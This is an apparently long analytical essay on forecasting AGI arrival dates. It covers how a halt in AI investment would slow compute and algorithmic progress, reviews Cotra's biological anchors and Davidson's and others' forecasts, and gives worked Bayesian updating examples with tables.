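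A funding stop would also weaken a financial feedback loop, in which better AI normally brings a developer more revenue and investment to spend on compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, and point out that developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. If investors no longer responded to better models with more money, only revenue from customers and the feedback within research could sustain growth.

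### Moving compute into training

After total investment slows, a developer can keep increasing the size of its training runs by giving them a larger share of its compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years.

In 2024, OpenAI had plenty of room to shift compute into final training runs. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of its R&D compute that year went into those runs, and 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Raising the 10% to 50% would allow one year of fivefold growth in compute for final runs. Raising it to 100% would allow about five more months of growth at that rate, but leave no compute for experiments.

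The drawback would appear later, through slower algorithmic progress. Moving from 10% to 50% cuts experimental compute by 44%, from 90% of the total to 50%. If research output is proportional to experimental compute (λ = 1), algorithmic progress immediately slows by 44%. The developer would get one impressive model and then a sharper slowdown. This could mislead forecasters, because the largest training run on record might come a year or two after funding had stopped.

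A developer could also free up compute for research by limiting its free products, which use a lot of computing and bring in little money. Taking compute from paying customers would reduce revenue just when investors were no longer covering the shortfall. A company with large debts or purchase commitments might well move chips from research to paying customers instead. Capability progress would then slow sooner than the table suggests, even if every chip kept running.

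### Bankruptcies and governments

If some AI companies failed, the survivors could buy or rent the failed companies' chips cheaply. This would help the leading developers but would not increase the world's total compute. Suppose three developers have equal amounts of compute and one fails. If the other two split its chips, each would have 1.5 times as much compute as before, which equals about four months of growth at 3.3-fold a year. If one developer ended up with all the chips, it would gain about 11 months. These gains come only once, and engineers would still have to make chips on separate sites work together.

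New chips might also get cheaper. Greenblatt expected Nvidia's profit margins to mostly disappear by 2030, making data centres that use its chips 30% to 60% cheaper. But buyers gain from lower margins only once, and even a 60% saving is worth less than three years of growth on a flat budget. Low prices don't bring back large budgets either. Nesov estimated that the largest projects of the telecom boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money. Twenty-five years later, the hyperscalers were each spending about $80 billion a year, only three to four times as much. If AI budgets recovered that slowly, cheap chips would make up for only a small part of the lost growth.

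Governments could replace some of the missing money, especially if they saw AI as a matter of national security, but replacing all of it would be very expensive. If the four largest hyperscalers held their spending at $740 billion in 2027 instead of raising it by 57%, governments would have to contribute about $420 billion that year to keep the total on trend. The gap would be much larger in 2028.

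Keeping a single frontier project going would be far cheaper. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's whole Wisconsin site to cost $85.7 billion over several years, which a large government could afford. Public money might therefore keep the biggest training runs growing while compute for experiments and for most companies stagnated. The money would probably arrive late, because legislators would first have to recognize the problem and agree on a budget, and they would be hard to persuade in the first year, while models were still improving almost as fast as before.

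## Updating gradually on the compute and algorithms still needed

How long a slowdown would delay AGI depends on how much more effective compute is needed when the slowdown begins. Since 2020, forecasters have estimated this gap and how fast developers are closing it, and have revised their AGI dates when either estimate changed.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

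Nobody knew how much compute such a model would need. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and made six rough estimates of the compute needed to produce something similar. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the median of each estimate, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight she put on it.

| Anchor | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's calculation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
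| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not given | 10% |

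The horizon here is roughly how much experience a model needs before its developer can tell whether a change has improved it. It differs from METR's time horizon, though both are measured in units of time. Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

She then projected how much compute a developer could buy. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a 2023 comparison, describes her spending path. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that, it would grow with the economy, at about 3% a year. American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so spending growth would slow in the early 2040s, at about $400 billion a run.

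Cotra also assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Effective compute would therefore grow about 2.5-fold a year (0.39 orders of magnitude) until spending levelled off, and 1.8-fold a year (0.25 orders) afterwards. Her forecast thus already included a compute slowdown, but it came late and reduced annual growth, measured in orders of magnitude, by only about a third, because cheaper chips and better algorithms supplied most of the growth.

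Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and rounded the median to 2050.

### What moved her estimate

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

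The most important change was in what she thought a model would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, especially in science. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research, because models that could do that could quickly build models for the other jobs. She put more weight on the lower compute estimates because automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and because she thought AI research could be learned from fairly short tasks.

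She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting that alone brings the date forward by about two and a half years, at a rate of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. Language models had also kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.

Her new figures implied an almost 4% chance of transformative AI per year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% per year in the decade after. When readers objected that this drop was too steep, she replied that the spending boom could not last if it failed to produce such AI.

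Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative. According to an automatic summary of her January post on the same site, she had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. In 2022, she had adopted a similar milestone and given it a 15% chance by 2030.

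### Davidson's effective compute gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, started from a later point. He asked how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to automating all of them, which is close to AGI as defined here.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured the distance to AGI in effective compute and assumed that AGI would come from improving and enlarging existing kinds of systems.

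Davidson's best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* was that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and he interpolated between the two. If every tenfold increase added the same share of tasks, AI could automate 40% after the first, 60% after the second, 80% after the third and everything after the fourth. With one tenfold increase a year, that would take four years. Davidson's model moves faster because AI that can do part of the work also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Its advantage over Cotra's approach is that forecasters can check the intermediate levels as AI reaches them.

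In 2025 John Crox reran the model with newer data. *Takeoff speeds update* moved the date for full economic automation from around 2040 to 2030. Crox assumed faster growth in the inputs and also lowered the estimate of the compute needed for AGI, because AI systems at the time could apparently already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks.

### The cost of a wrong speed

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used Crox's work to find where the earlier forecasts had gone wrong. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. (The 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 above because Cotra expected spending to surge until 2025.)

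They were close on spending and chip prices, but they assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year, when the measured rate was threefold. That difference accounts for about three-quarters of their error in the speed of progress. The middle of Cotra's range was about twelve orders of magnitude more compute than the leading model of 2020 used. Closing that gap would take until about 2042 at the expected speed and until about 2032 at the measured speed.

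Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised her model for using single values for inputs like this instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on early dates, even with the same central guess.

### An example with eight orders of magnitude

These revisions all came from learning more about how much compute and algorithmic progress AGI still needs, or how fast compute and algorithms are advancing. A forecaster also learns something each year simply because AGI hasn't arrived.

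Suppose AGI needs more effective compute than we have today, but we don't know how much more. We assign a 10% probability to each of the next eight orders of magnitude being the one that is enough, and the remaining 20% to AGI needing more than that or never arriving. If developers add one order of magnitude a year, slightly slower than the present pace, the cumulative probability reaches 50% in year 5, so that is the median arrival date.

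After four years without AGI, we can rule out the first four orders, which held 40% of the probability. We rescale the remaining 60% to total 100%, so the fifth order's chance rises from 10% to 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7%. The next three orders hold half of the remaining probability, so the median is now year 7.

| Years without AGI | Original probability remaining | Chance that the next order suffices | Chance of "more, or never" | Median |
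|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 20% | Year 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 12.5% | 25% | Year 6 |
| 4 | 60% | 16.7% | 33% | Year 7 |
| 6 | 40% | 25% | 50% | Year 8 |
| 7 | 30% | 33% | 67% | After year 8, or never |

Under these assumptions, each year of failure delays the median date for AGI by half a year while raising the chance that the next order of magnitude will be enough. Both can be true because we have fewer orders left to try but have also used up some of the time. We also become more doubtful that AGI lies within the eight orders. By year 7, we put the chance that it doesn't above 50%, so the median no longer has a definite date.

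The smooth delay comes partly from spreading the probability evenly. The next table compares four priors (sets of probabilities held before seeing the evidence), each of which assigns 20% to "more, or never".

| Prior over the eight orders | Chance for the first order | Chance for the fifth after four failures | Median at the start | Median after four failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 10% each | 10% | 16.7% | Year 5 | Year 7 |
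| Concentrated in the middle: 2, 5, 10, 23, 23, 10, 5, 2% | 2% | 38% | Year 5 | Year 6 |
| Same chance at every order reached | 18.2% | 18.2% | Year 4 | Year 8 |
| Concentrated at the start: 30, 20, 10, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2% | 30% | 14.7% | Year 2 | After year 8, or never |

Someone who had good reason to expect success around the fourth or fifth order of magnitude should lose little confidence after four failures, but someone who thought that AGI was either very close or out of reach should lose most of theirs. In the third row, we learn nothing about the next step from failure, so the median date moves back a full year every year.

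Cotra's model is just as sensitive to its starting distribution. A commenter on the 2023 comparison replaced only her distribution for the compute needed and got a median of about 2030. Keeping her distribution but using slower growth estimates from a forecasting tournament moves the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Those slower estimates were poor, though, since GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, already more than the tournament's forecast for the most expensive run by 2024.

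The example leaves out most of the evidence forecasters see in a year. If systems improve as fast as expected, "never" should become less likely, even though AGI hasn't arrived. The dates also assume that developers keep crossing one order of magnitude a year, which they would not do if funding stopped.

### How algorithms close the gap

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed to train AGI falls tenfold in 2.1 years, which closes the gap as much as buying ten times as much compute. The same tenfold fall takes 3.3 years if algorithms improve twofold a year, and 1.3 years if they improve sixfold. These gains don't require a larger training budget, though researchers need compute to find them.

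Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system that doesn't exist yet. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of nine months.

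| Estimate | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption in 2020 | 1.3–1.4× |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5× |
| Epoch AI's figure in Astral Codex Ten's review | 3.0× |
| Bengio and colleagues | 3× (range 2–6×) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, from time horizons | 3.5× (range 2–37×) |
| Highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite | 10× |

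Threefold a year is still the best central estimate of algorithmic progress, and most recent work uses it. At that rate, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, and algorithms supply about two-fifths of this. A commenter under *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* also attributed two-fifths to algorithms, with two-fifths from spending and one-fifth from cheaper hardware.

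Astral Codex Ten reported that the measured rate varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by the end of the decade. Some methods also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so small experiments can't show how much those methods would save at the frontier. Outsiders can't repeat the large experiments because developers publish little about their best methods.

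Researchers also can't measure how much compute a new method saves if the old method couldn't do the same task at any affordable scale, because they have no figure for the old method to compare against. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer of the work behind the 2023 comparison, argued that benchmark studies underestimate progress for this reason.

Placing a recent model on Cotra's scale shows how this uncertainty affects a forecast date. Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, that is equivalent to 243 times as much compute in 2020 terms, or 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP. This is above the middle of her lowest anchor, the lifetime of a human brain, and 5.4 orders of magnitude below her medium-horizon anchor. At 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the leading models would reach the medium-horizon anchor in early 2030. If algorithms have instead been improving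 twofold a year and continue to, the date would be late 2031, and if the past and future rate is sixfold, it would be early 2028.

Training runs at the lowest anchor's compute level did not produce transformative AI, but this changes the estimate little compared with that spread. Cotra gave that anchor a weight of only 5%, so removing it raises the short-horizon anchor's weight from 15% to 15.8%.

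### If AGI needs a new method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected to Cotra's whole approach. He expected AGI to come from a change of method that no measure of algorithmic efficiency could capture. If current methods would never produce AGI however large the training run, the compute they "require" is undefined, and so is the remaining gap. Cotra's 10% for "more than any of these" and the 20% in the example partly account for this possibility, but neither figure estimates when a new method would arrive.

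Astral Codex Ten's review found no such break by early 2026, because capabilities had kept improving fairly predictably. The objection is weaker than it was in 2020, but the acceleration that came with reasoning models shows that it still has some force. Forecasters can classify that acceleration as algorithmic progress afterwards, but nobody could have predicted it from the earlier trend.

In 2023, Patel put a 70% chance on scaling, better algorithms and better hardware leading to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance on language models and anything like them failing. Some of the evidence he gave for the sceptical side is now outdated, such as the claim that no one had used reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities.

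*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, describes a slow scenario in which AGI requires several more breakthroughs as important as reasoning models, and these arrive only every few years. If AGI needs three of them and each takes three years on average, the expected wait is nine years, and it falls to six when researchers find the first. Someone who holds this view should update in jumps when breakthroughs come, and give less weight to how many orders of magnitude compute has grown. More compute could still bring the breakthroughs sooner by letting researchers run more experiments.

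A new method could also make AGI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find one before the 2050s if existing methods would take that long, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

### How well benchmarks measure the gap

Forecasters have to infer the remaining gap from tests, and most tests consist of self-contained tasks with clear answers because those are the easiest to mark. Patel's sceptic complained that many questions in a popular benchmark tested only memory. Even when the questions are harder, mastering a benchmark shows only that the gap has shrunk. Models have now solved nearly all of FrontierMath, but we still don't know how far they are from doing a whole job with unclear goals and slow feedback.

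Time horizons are meant to be a better measure because they are expressed in units of human work. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) projected that systems could complete one-month tasks 80% of the time in four years if time horizons doubled every 170 days. With the four-month doubling time in METR's newer data, it would take just under three years.

The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. This milestone comes before AGI. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters' dates had moved only slightly earlier. Their method still depends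 on whether skill at METR's software tasks carries over to messier work.

An error in estimating the gap shifts our forecast date more when effective compute grows slowly. If we have underestimated the gap by two orders of magnitude, our date is 1.7 years too early with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, and about five years too early at the 2.5-fold annual growth Cotra expected after 2025.

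## Adding a sudden stop to a forecast

A forecaster who wants to estimate when developers will close the remaining gap to AGI has to assume how fast they will close it. Updating the forecast gradually works well while that speed changes slowly. If investors could stop funding growth within a year, the forecast also needs a cutoff, after which AGI is much less likely to arrive in any given year.

### The case for 2030 or much later

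The best-known argument for a cutoff comes from a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, wrote that he had once thought it unreasonable to single out this decade, since nobody knew what AGI would take. He changed his mind because that uncertainty concerns orders of magnitude of effective compute, and developers cross those at a very uneven rate. He expected them to cross more than ten in the 2020s. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, had managed 1 to 1.5 a decade at its best. (By AGI he meant a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer.)

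He argued that most of the current pace of AI progress comes from gains that developers can make only once. Spending on a leading model has risen from a million dollars and is heading towards clusters of chips that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. After that, it can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year. Chip designers have already specialised their products for AI and cut the precision of the arithmetic from 64 bits to 8, which leaves little more to cut. Research teams also can't keep multiplying once most of the best technical graduates work on AI. He concluded that if the expansion doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI "might be a long way out".

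He claimed this only for the most likely year, not for the median. The earlier example shows the difference. It assumed a 10% chance of AGI in each of the next eight orders of magnitude, and progress of one order a year. If we know from the start that progress will drop to a quarter of an order a year after year 4, each of the first four years has a 10% chance of AGI and each later year has 2.5%. The most likely years are the first four, but the median is year 8.

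Benjamin Todd's article for 80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion, mainly from the supply of chips. AI already takes about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, so once that share doubles, further growth will depend on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines to print the circuits, and only ASML makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip output from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year (1.2 × 1.3), and progress that used to take two years would take three to five.

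Todd very roughly gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to its arriving more slowly but still before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. They imply that the yearly chance of arrival falls less sharply than "2030 or much later" suggests. If the fast case means arrival by the end of 2028 or 2029, the chance is 15% to 20% a year until then, and about 10% a year from then to 2036.

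### How well the premises hold

Both versions assume that the inputs can't keep growing at this rate, that progress depends on their growth, and that the effective compute needed for AGI could fall anywhere within a wide range.

Growth in the inputs must slow eventually, but the date is uncertain, as CSET's premature warning in 2022 showed. Todd points out that companies could pay trillions of dollars for larger systems if AI revenue also reached trillions, which would take one to three years on recent trends. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years and could invest far more if its customers were that rich. But Todd's revenue trend ends in September 2026, with growth of 5.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's revenue has hardly grown since. The chip limit also looks close. At the 1.65-fold yearly growth that the commenter on Nesov's post assumed, AI's use of advanced chip production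 would double in about 17 months, long before a factory begun today could open.

The link between inputs and progress is looser. Aschenbrenner called algorithms the most uncertain part of his projection for the 2030s. Todd expects researchers to find a new driver of progress, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, every one or two years, and something as important as deep learning about once a decade. That forecast applies while compute and research talent keep growing, so a slowdown would probably make new drivers rarer. AI that does the research itself would be a more complete way around funding and talent limits. If developers build it before funding stops growing, the yearly chance of AGI could rise after 2030 even on flat budgets.

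Something other than compute may also be holding AGI back. Todd lists jobs that AI might learn only through years of use in the real economy, and a missing method may take time to find however fast data centres grow. Suppose AGI has a 3% chance each year of arriving through a discovery that doesn't depend on growing compute, on top of a 10% chance from crossing another order of magnitude. Cutting the pace of progress to a quarter then lowers the yearly chance from about 13% to 5.5%, a fall of somewhat more than half instead of three-quarters. A forecaster who gives such discoveries more weight should expect an even lower peak.

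### A stop in year 4

Aschenbrenner and Todd describe a slowdown that people can see coming. But a funding stop could come in any year, and the example can show how much that possibility should change a forecast.

After four years without AGI, with 60% of the original probability left, the next order had a 16.7% chance of being enough and the median was year 7. Suppose instead that funding stops at the end of year 4 and progress drops at once to 0.25 orders a year. (Compute and algorithms would supply 0.29 orders if each grew 1.4-fold a year.) Developers cross only a quarter of the next order in year 5, so

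chance of AGI in year 5 = 0.25 × 10% ÷ 60% = 4.2%.

Half of the remaining probability lies in the next three orders, so

median = 4 + 3 ÷ 0.25 = year 16.

The median moves by nine years even though we have learned nothing about how much compute AGI needs. The result depends heavily on how far progress slows, how quickly, and for how long.

| After year 4 | Chance of AGI in year 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|
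| Growth continues | 16.7% | Year 7 |
| Progress halves at once | 8.3% | Year 10 |
| Progress drops to a quarter at once | 4.2% | Year 16 |
| The same, but full speed returns after four years | 4.2% | Year 10 |
| Progress slows gradually, as estimated earlier for a flat budget | about 12% | Year 10 or 11 |

The last row takes its pace for the years after a stop from Whitfill and colleagues' equations, and is the most realistic for a developer whose budget levels off. The sudden drop to a quarter is closer to what would happen if developers also went bankrupt or had to shift their chips to serving paying customers.

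### When a slower pace costs only a year

Some people who expect AGI soon think a funding stop would hardly matter. They reason that if spending levels off, progress slows by two-fifths, the share that came from rising spending. Algorithms keep improving and hardware keeps getting cheaper, so the remaining time less than doubles. If AGI was due in 2029 and spending levels off in 2028, even a halved pace delays it only to 2030.

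The arithmetic is right for a small gap. In general,

delay = years left at the old pace × (old pace ÷ new pace − 1).

With one year left, halving the pace adds one year and quartering it adds three. With three years left, the same slowdowns add three years and nine. If the slowdown were gradual, the delay with one year left would be only about five or six months, because developers would cover most of the one remaining order of magnitude in the first year.

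But algorithmic progress would slow too, so the pace would eventually fall well below half. The argument also depends on AGI being close when the money runs out, which nobody can check in advance. In the example, the chance that only one order of magnitude remains after four years is one in six.

### Including the risk from the start

A forecaster who thinks a stop is possible shouldn't wait for it before changing the forecast. Suppose funding has a 15% chance of stopping at the end of each year, and a stop permanently cuts progress to a quarter of an order a year. The chance that growth is still intact at the start of year t is 0.85^(t−1), so on average

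orders crossed in year t = 0.85^(t−1) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.85^(t−1)).

In year 3, for instance, there is a 72% chance that growth is still intact, so developers cross an average of 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.79 orders of magnitude that year. Each order of magnitude carries a 10% chance of AGI, so the chance of AGI arriving in year 3, as estimated at the start, is 7.9%.

| Year | Growth still intact | Average orders crossed | Chance of AGI that year | Total so far | Chance that year if AGI hasn't arrived |
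|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.89 | 8.9% | 18.9% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 72% | 0.79 | 7.9% | 26.8% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 61% | 0.71 | 7.1% | 33.9% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 52% | 0.64 | 6.4% | 40.3% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 44% | 0.58 | 5.8% | 46.1% | 9.8% |
| 7 | 38% | 0.53 | 5.3% | 51.5% | 9.9% |
| 8 | 32% | 0.49 | 4.9% | 56.4% | 10.1% |

Over eight years, developers cross an average of 5.64 orders of magnitude instead of 8, so the chance of AGI is 56% instead of 80%. The risk of a stop moves the median arrival of AGI from year 5 to year 7, even though no stop has happened yet.

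The 15% annual risk of a stop is only an illustration. It is several times the crude historical rate of collapses in AI funding, which is 1.4% to 2.9% a year. With a 3% annual risk, the chance of AGI within eight years would be 74%, and with a 30% risk it would be 44%. A small risk therefore changes the forecast little, and a forecaster who uses a large one needs a specific reason, such as the debts AI companies now carry.

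Once a forecast includes the risk of a sudden stop, good news should shorten the expected time to AGI slightly, and bad news should lengthen it a lot. The end of year 4 is again a useful example. Growth is intact, AGI has not arrived, and forecasters are about to learn whether funding will stop.

| News at the end of year 4 | Chance of AGI by the end of year 8 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50.5% | Year 8 |
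| Funding continues | 56.5% | Middle of year 8 |
| Funding stops | 16.7% | Year 16 |

"Year 8" means the end of that year, so the good news brings the median forward by about half a year, while the bad news pushes it back by eight years. Weighted by the probability of each kind of news, the two updated chances average to the original one, since 0.85 × 56.5% + 0.15 × 16.7% is 50.5%. If they didn't, the forecaster would expect to change the forecast in a particular direction, and should have changed it already.

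This also explains why a forecast that includes the risk of a stop can change less in years when funding holds. Without that risk, four years without AGI moved the median from year 5 to year 7. With it, four such years with funding intact move the median only from late in year 7 to the middle of year 8. Ruling out four orders of magnitude pushes the median later, but having avoided four possible stops partly offsets this.

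### What forecasters can learn from a stop

So far the example treats a stop as bad luck, unrelated to how hard AGI is to build, but disappointing AI can also drive investors away. Suppose a disappointing world and a promising world are equally likely, and the risk that funding stops this year is 30% in the first and 10% in the second. After a stop, the probability of the disappointing world is

(0.5 × 30%) ÷ (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%) = 75%.

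A year without a stop lowers it from 50% to 44%.

A stop lowers the chance of AGI both by slowing scaling and by making the disappointing world more likely. To compare the two effects, suppose the next order of magnitude has an 8.3% chance of being enough for AGI in the disappointing world and a 25% chance in the promising one. With equal weights, the average is the 16.7% used earlier. After a stop, the disappointing world gets three times the weight of the promising one, and the average falls to 12.5%. At a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, the chance of AGI in year 5 is then 3.1%, compared with 4.2% if the stop were just bad luck and the weights stayed equal. In this example, the slower pace lowers the chance far more than the change in weights does.

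The cause of the stop determines how much we should learn from it. If a rise in interest rates has a 12% chance of ending the boom in the disappointing world and a 10% chance in the promising one, a stop for that reason raises the probability of the disappointing world only to 55%. A shortage of chip factories could even be encouraging, because it is more likely when customers want more AI than anyone can supply. If the chance of a shortage ending the boom is 10% in the disappointing world and 20% in the promising one, such a stop lowers the probability of the disappointing world to 33%, even though all three stops could slow compute by the same amount.

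Forecasters can easily count the same news twice. Someone who has already become more pessimistic because OpenAI's revenue stalled shouldn't treat a sudden stop caused by that stall as new evidence of weak demand. The forecast should still change, but only because the stop would slow progress.

### Multiplying the risks

Published forecasts treat stops very differently. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) explicitly includes them in a chain of ten probabilities. Its milestone is AI that does most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, which is more demanding than AGI as defined here because it includes physical work by cheap robots.

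The probabilities of the five technical and industrial steps are 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46%, which multiply to 1.1%. The other five factors are the chances of avoiding a derailment.

| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Regulation by governments | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself, for example by advising caution | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

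These probabilities multiply to 38%, which brings the result down to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a depression happens once every 200 years, or about a 10% chance in 20 years, and that it would have a 50% chance of delaying the milestone beyond 2043. They didn't include a separate estimate for a collapse limited to AI funding, though such collapses have been roughly three to six times as frequent as the depressions they assumed.

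Critics replied that the factors were not properly conditioned on one another, because each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. In a world with highly capable AI and a huge expansion of chip factories, investors would have unusually good reasons to keep investing, so a depression should be less likely than in the past and do less damage. One critic thought that perhaps 1 in 10 financial crises would seriously delay AI in such a world, instead of 1 in 2. The critics also complained that the chain included the harm a war could do to AI progress but not the extra investment it might bring.

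Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated the charge. They raised their estimates for war and regulation because AI was advancing, and lowered their estimate for natural pandemics. They also answered that AGI can't speed up the construction of the factories needed to train it. That is a fair point about AGI itself, but the weaker systems that come before it can already attract money, as Anthropic's revenue and share sale show.

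The critics seem right about depressions, but raising the 95% to 99% still leaves the total at 0.4%. Their point matters more for the method, because stops are most likely in worlds where AI progress disappoints and AGI was unlikely anyway. Multiplying averages therefore exaggerates how much stops reduce the chance of AGI. If any stop in the two worlds above comes at the start of year 5, using the average risk of 20% gives a 14.2% chance of AGI that year, while working out each world separately gives 14.8%. The gap is small over one year, but it grows with every further factor that depends on the same unknown facts.

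### Dates that leave stops out

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's forecasters state in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before August 2026 this was unclear, because the project's supporting documents implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. They give government intervention as an example of such a slowdown, but a loss of funding would also be one. Their model does let compute growth decline gradually.

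These forecasters revise their dates in small steps. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their dates back during 2025, then moved them earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. They also compare events with *AI 2027*, the scenario they published in 2025, and estimate that real progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. This is a good way to detect a gradual slowdown, but it can't be used to predict a sudden stop, because capabilities lag behind funding.

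One of the three forecasters lowered the model's probabilities to allow for whatever it might be missing. He reduced the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. A reader who wants to include a funding stop has to add it separately. Suppose a stop has a 30% chance of coming early enough to affect the 2030 forecast, and would halve that chance of an automated coder. The model's 70% then falls to 59.5% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 35%), a drop about as large as the forecaster's allowance for everything unknown. The same adjustment lowers his own 60% to 51%.

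### Forecasts that combine everything

Survey forecasts should in principle account for every possible delay. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for when was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

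Multiplying the experts' figures puts the total chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The yearly chance, if AGI hasn't already arrived, is then about 1.7% until 2039, 2.6% until 2050 and 2.7% until 2065, with no peak around 2030. The lack of a peak may be partly because the experts underestimate the present pace. Their median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

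In February 2026, the public forecasts on the website Metaculus, as quoted in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, were much earlier, giving a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. They imply a yearly chance of 7% to 9% at first and about 10% afterwards, so they don't show a peak by 2030 either.

These forecasters may have included the risk of a stop even though their curve is flat. In the example with a 15% yearly risk, every possible stop caused a sharp drop, but the last column still stayed close to 10% for eight years because the drops came in different years and averaged out. After a funding stop, anyone using such a forecast would have to revise it sharply, even if it had correctly included the risk.
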